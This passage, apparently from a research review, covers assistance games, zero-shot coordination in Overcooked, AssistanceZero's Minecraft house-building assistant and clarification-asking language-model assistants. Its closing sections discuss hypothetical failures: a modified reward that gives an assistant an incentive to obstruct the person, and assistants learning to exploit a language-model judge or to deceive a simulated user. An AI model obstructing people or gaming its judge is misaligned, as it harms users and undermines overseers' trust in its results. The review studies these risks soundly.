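The population-trained agents failed in much the same way as the self-play agents, which also counted against the remedy that Woodward and colleagues had in mind. But a population helps only if its members behave differently, and this kind of population repeatedly replaces its worst members with modified copies of its best, which probably makes them more alike.

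### What makes a new partner difficult

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, measured how much worse agents perform with a partner from a separate training run. Their population method keeps independently trained agents, including early and unskilled versions, as training partners. In the table, a "new" partner comes from another run of the same method. The first row covers a four-agent game, and the rest cover *Overcooked* kitchens.

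| Game | Self-play, familiar partner | Self-play, new partner | Population, new partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Destination Spread | 990 | 77 | 236 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 166 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 140 |
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 107 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 227 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 500 | 499 | 479 |

Multi-Destination Spread takes place on a 5×5 grid, the same size as the fruit game. Four agents start in the centre and must reach four different goals. They can divide the goals among themselves in 24 equally good ways, and agents from different runs rarely agree on one. In Asymmetric Advantages, however, self-play agents do almost as well with a new partner. This supports Shah's reasoning but refines it. The difficulty of working with a new partner depends on how many incompatible ways there are to play well, and a small game can have many.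 The fruit game was an easy case because walking towards a lemon is a natural sign of wanting lemons.

The population column supports Woodward and colleagues' remedy, though 236 out of a possible 1,000 or so is a poor score. Kang and colleagues do better by choosing how the training partners differ. They penalise partners for entering particular states, so the partners have to find other ways to do the task, and then train the main agent with them. The agent scores 957 with new partners in Multi-Destination Spread and 316 in Coordination Ring. In a study with 40 people, it beat six alternatives in all five kitchens, although scores with people were generally lower than scores between agents.

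Carroll and colleagues had also suggested that training an agent in many different kitchens might force it to learn general habits that suit people. Jha and colleagues tried this in 2025 and found that it helped even with self-play. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that it isn't always enough. In a game where two agents must meet at one of two locations, agents trained this way still formed private conventions. With new partners and locations, they earned about half as much as agents trained with both varied partners and varied locations.

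Zhang and colleagues then tested six kinds of agent with 73 people in two *Overcooked* kitchens. The agent with both kinds of variety scored best, although it had never trained in either kitchen and most of the other agents had. Training took three billion steps per agent, compared with 40 million in Experiment 4.

An agent can also adapt to a partner during the game. *Overcooked* shows both players everything, but an assistant often cannot see the person it is helping. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, limited each agent's view in a similar cooking game and trained part of the network to predict where the unseen partner was and what it would do next. With unfamiliar artificial partners in one kitchen, adding these predictions raised the average score from 181.6 to 249.0, even though the network already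 had a recurrent memory. The agent also did best with 66 human participants, who most often ranked it first of three. The assistants in Experiment 4 had only a memory trained by reward, so training them to predict the principal's behaviour might have reduced their wrong guesses.

By 2026, agents can cooperate with strangers in games where plain self-play fails badly. But these recent studies scored the human participants on the game's own reward, which the agents had trained on, so they did not test whether the agents could cope with a person who wants something else, as an assistant also has to.

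*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person playing *Overcooked* who dislikes onions and collects only tomatoes. An agent trained with a population of self-play partners adds onions anyway, ruining the tomato soup. Its training partners cooked in different ways, but all pursued the same reward. A population of principals for an assistance game would need to vary in what they want as well as in how they move. Woodward and colleagues varied the goal, but only between lemons and plums.

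## Whether learning works in larger games and keeps the safety argument

The house-building game designed by Laidlaw and colleagues has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with two in the fruit game. In it, a person and an assistant build a house together in a simplified version of *Minecraft*, a video game about placing blocks. Only the person can see a blueprint of the finished house.

The building site is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding air or one of nine kinds of block. At each of up to 1,500 steps, a player may move, place a block, break one or do nothing. Both players earn +1 when either makes a change the blueprint calls for, and −1 when either makes a change that someone will have to undo. Each player has over 20,000 actions, counting every cell and block type, though only a few are possible at any moment. Exact planning is infeasible because an assistant with 20,000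 actions would have more than 10⁸⁶⁰⁰⁰ two-step plans, whereas one with five moves had 15,625.

### Why reward alone was not enough

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard training method that makes a network more likely to repeat actions that led to high reward. It is model-free, meaning the network doesn't predict what will happen next. The training partner was a program that imitates recorded human players. The table gives results on houses the assistants had not seen in training. Each PPO row after the first adds a change to the row above. The third column counts the blocks the simulated person placed or broke.

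| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO with memory | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| + reward for own actions only | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| + extra training on correct blocks | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

PPO easily learns to build a house when it can see the blueprint, so the difficulty comes from the hidden goal. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the difficulty to noise in the reward. Many of the points come from the person's actions, which the assistant barely influences. A sensible guess about the house will sometimes lose a point, and hundreds of later steps make the effect of any single action hard to detect.

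The assistant has to use this noisy signal to learn to predict the house and to act on its predictions at the same time. Placing a block helps on average only if the block is more than 50% likely to be right. An untrained assistant is usually wrong, so it first learns to build nothing, and then it gets little feedback on its guesses.

Woodward, Finn and Hausman's assistants also had to learn to predict and to act from reward alone, but in their game a random guess was right half the time. PPO's failure makes it doubtful that reward alone would be enough with thousands of goals, though it does not test their method directly, because their method uses a different learning rule and also trains the principal.

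### Separating prediction from action

The algorithm that succeeded, AssistanceZero, is based on AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go. AlphaZero combines a neural network with tree search, which looks ahead by trying out sequences of moves. The search requires rules that give the result of each move and the score. An assistant has no such rules, because the next state depends on what the person does and the score depends on the hidden blueprint.

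AssistanceZero therefore uses a network with four outputs. Two of them are inherited from AlphaZero: which actions look promising, and how much reward to expect from here on. The third predicts the person's next action, and the fourth predicts the house. A search then runs as follows:

1. Pick a promising action for the assistant.
2. Draw an action for the person from the network's prediction.
3. Work out the resulting state, and estimate the reward from the predicted house.
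4. Add both actions to the history, let the network revise its predictions, and look one step further ahead.

After many such simulations, the assistant favours the action the search chose most often. Suppose the network estimates an 80% chance that an empty cell should be brick. Placing a brick there has an expected reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. At 40% the expected reward is −0.2, so it is better to wait or do something else.

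The network gives a probability for each block type in each cell, which takes 11,000 numbers, instead of listing all 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. These probabilities are enough to score the next action because the reward for a block depends only on its own cell. They can't directly represent a belief such as "the roof is all stone or all wood", but the network can revise its predictions for the rest of the roof once the first roof block appears.

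The training signal for the predictions is also much clearer than reward. The training program has the blueprint, so it can compare the predicted house with it cell by cell. With this method, the assistant built 27% of the house, and the simulated person's actions fell from 200 to 158. Together they completed more of the house than the person did alone.

Further tests support most of the diagnosis. Adding the same prediction task to PPO's training reduced the best variant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%, so learning to predict is not enough unless the predictions also guide the choice of action. Memory was also essential, as it was in the fruit game, and AssistanceZero built nothing useful without it.

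Tree search, however, mattered only during training. The network learns to copy the search's choices, and once trained it did just as well without searching, building 27.3% of the house.

### The human model

Laidlaw and colleagues fix a human model first and then train only the assistant, which turns the game into a single-agent POMDP. Because the model never adapts, the two players can't invent private conventions. But the simulated person also can't learn to teach the way the principal does in the office-supplies example. The assistant is trained to respond best to one kind of person, and the resulting pair of policies may be worse than the best possible pair.

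The assistant's usefulness then depends on how closely the model resembles real people. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models, four of which appear below. Prediction error is the cross-entropy between each model's predictions and the moves of people building alone, and lower is better.

| Builder | Prediction error | House built after 5 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 96% | 100% |
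| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation with search | 1.98 | 44% | 91% |
| People | – | 42% | 95% |

The models trained purely on reward build much faster than people and predict their moves badly. Assistants trained with these models did worst when paired with other human models. The imitation model learned from 18 games by five people. It predicts single moves well, but its small errors add up and it builds too slowly. Adding a search that favors rewarding moves but stays close to the imitation model's choices brings the pace close to that of people. Laidlaw and colleagues chose this combined model to train their final assistant.

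Sixteen people then tested the final assistant. After a practice round, each built the same house four more times: alone, and with the AssistanceZero assistant, an imitation-trained assistant and an experienced human player, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 on average, the imitation-trained one 1.7 and the human player 4.0.

They also needed fewer building actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. The evidence for this is modest, because the study was small and the result was significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. The comparison with the imitation-trained assistant is also limited, because that assistant had only about nine games of expert help to copy.

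Participants were impressed by how the assistant handled corrections. When someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it often removed the other wrong ones. In the fruit game, by contrast, the assistants that guessed wrong never recovered.

For claim (b), that good approximate solutions are out of reach in practice, this is a much better test than the fruit game, because no exact solver could handle it. Nobody knows how well an optimal assistant would do, but the expert's higher rating suggests plenty of room for improvement.

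### Assistants that ask in words

Goals expressed in language don't divide neatly into cells. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) treat a conversation as an assistance game and call exact planning in it intractable. Their assistant, REVOIR, uses a language model to propose several goals the user might have and to weight each by how well it fits the conversation. The weighted list serves as an approximate belief.

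REVOIR then compares asking with acting. It simulates the user's possible answers to a question, updates the belief after each one, and estimates how much better its next action would be. It asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden on the user of reading and answering.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the user wants oat milk with probability 60% and cow's milk with probability 40%, and that the right choice is worth 1. Choosing oat milk without asking is worth 0.6 on average. Asking reveals which milk the user wants but subtracts 0.1, so it is worth 0.9 and the assistant should ask. But if the user can correct a wrong choice, and the correction also subtracts 0.1, choosing oat milk first is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so the assistant should act without asking.

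Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as being served drinks first. When it had example users to learn from, REVOIR satisfied 58.8% of their preferences and 56.0% of new users' preferences. A language model fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also scored around six points higher than an assistant that always asked. Without examples, it roughly matched that assistant while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

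The higher satisfaction is stronger evidence for REVOIR than the smaller number of questions, because the other methods were not designed to account for the burden of asking a question. REVOIR also had to ask all its questions before starting to cook, while the other methods could ask along the way. However, REVOIR looks only one question ahead, and the users in these tests were simulated.

Other researchers train assistants to decide whether to ask questions. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, had a language model practise on a simulated user and fine-tuned it on the conversations that scored best. The score was the accuracy of the final answer minus stated penalties for questions and length. As the penalty for a question rose from 0 to 20 accuracy points, the share of conversations in which the trained assistant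 asked fell from 55% to 18%. Before training, the same model asked more often when the penalty was higher.

More questions are not always better. Zeng, Das and colleagues (*Collaborative Theory of Mind*, 2026) trained an assistant that could ask a question, show a draft or finish. When they added a bonus that kept questions frequent, scores fell in mathematics, coding and writing. The bonus rewarded variety in the choice of action, so some of the extra questions may have come at bad moments.

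Zeng and colleagues' results also support the lesson of AssistanceZero. Training the assistant directly to predict the user's replies raised its accuracy in mathematics from 77.8% to 79.6% and its coding score from 47.0 to 51.1. An assistant trained on reward alone became little or no better at predicting the replies.

At least one of these methods has also worked with people. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) removed details from photograph descriptions and rewarded a language model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. Its recovery rate rose from 27.7% to 78.2%. In a study where 76 people tried to reproduce a photograph, the trained assistant produced closer matches than the untrained one, and people answered 2.81 questions per picture instead of 4.90. The questions were longer, but each picture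 took less time.

### Whether the assistant is really uncertain

These scores don't show whether claim (c) is true, that approximate solutions lose the guarantees that made assistance games attractive. Rohin Shah, who otherwise thinks well of the framework, has made the argument that applies most directly to trained networks. Deep learning searches through possible programs for one that scores well in training. For the safety argument to hold, that program must be uncertain about what people want and become less so by watching them. But training constrains only what the program does on the training inputs. Many programs behave identically on those inputs, and only some of them reason about human goals in this way.

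In the fruit game, one program might keep updating its estimate of whether the principal wants lemons or plums until the game ends, while another might settle on whichever fruit the principal approaches first. If principals in training always head straight for the right fruit, both programs earn the same reward. They act differently when a person starts off in the wrong direction and then turns back, which is when uncertainty would be useful.

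AssistanceZero partly addresses this problem because it has a component designed to represent the belief. A researcher can read off the probability that a cell is brick and check it against the blueprint, which is much harder with the 50 memory numbers of a fruit-game assistant. During search, the belief also affects behaviour as the theory describes. When the prediction is uncertain, building has a low expected reward, so waiting becomes more attractive.

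But a trained network produces the prediction, so Shah's argument applies to it too. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the predictor tended to overfit to the houses it had seen most recently, which a correct Bayesian belief would not do. After they added a penalty for moving too far from earlier predictions, the assistant's share of the building rose from 18.1% to 25.2%, though each figure is uncertain by about five percentage points. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses. Good predictions on them don't guarantee that the predictor will be suitably uncertain about a very different building, or about a person who behaves unlike the human model.

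The trained assistant also performs just as well without search. In that mode, it chooses actions with a network that learned to copy a planner, and no longer calculates each action's reward from the predicted house as the planner did. People can still inspect its belief about the house, but nothing guarantees that its actions will follow that belief in an unfamiliar situation.

An explicit belief would not be enough for safety, even if the assistant always used it. Shah also worries that assistance games may have narrow safety margins, since a slightly wrong model of how behaviour reveals preferences could lead to a wrong goal. He is unsure how serious this is, because people give a lot of evidence about their most important preferences, including by stating them.

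The attempts to make PPO work illustrate a more immediate risk. To reduce the noise, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own actions, and the variant that built 7.2% of the house was trained this way. They warn in a footnote that this no longer solves the assistance game and could be dangerous. The shared reward counts a correct block equally whoever places it, but with the modified reward the assistant loses the chance to earn a point whenever the person places one, so it has an incentive to get in the person's way.

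The scores show no sign that this happened, and AssistanceZero itself uses the shared reward. But the change removed the property the safety argument depends on. It was also a reasonable engineering step that improved the results, so a designer who looked only at the scores would have had good reason to keep it.

### Goals that the designers could already score

All of these systems were trained or tested on goals that a computer could score. Woodward and colleagues' program had a record of which fruit was worth a point, and the house-building program had the blueprint. The language-model studies used reference answers, software tests, lists of preferences and details that the researchers themselves had hidden. The assistant had to find out which goal applied, but someone had already specified what would count as achieving it.

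In the online discussion *Is CIRL a promising agenda*, one participant quotes the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who objects that designing an update rule that converges on a desirable goal is "just a reframing of the problem of specifying a desirable goal". On this view, the assistant's uncertainty is a distraction. The person who started the discussion replies that a reframing can still be a useful part of a solution. Woodward, Finn and Hausman's experiments support that reply for tasks like building a house, where inferring the goal saves the person from spelling it out. They don't address Ngo's objection, because the training program could always look up the right goal, which isn't possible for human values.

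Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending their method to general-purpose language models. The hidden goals would be written task descriptions. One language model would play the user, and another would use the description to judge whether the assistant had completed the task. They argue that this would reduce the assistant's incentive to deceive, because deceiving the simulated user would not fool the judge.

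The judge's verdict would then be the reward, so any mistakes in it would become part of the objective. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues checked the language-model judge in their question-answering test against human annotators, who agreed with it about the quality of 41 out of 57 answers. That may be good enough for comparing assistants, but an assistant trained at length against such a judge could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Assistance games were meant to avoid this problem of misstated objectives.

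A written description also assumes that the user has a settled goal. The people in Pranav M R and colleagues' study had one, because they could look at the target photograph at any time. But the researchers point out that people who delegate a task may be unsure what they want, change their minds partway through, or prefer to leave some decisions to the assistant.
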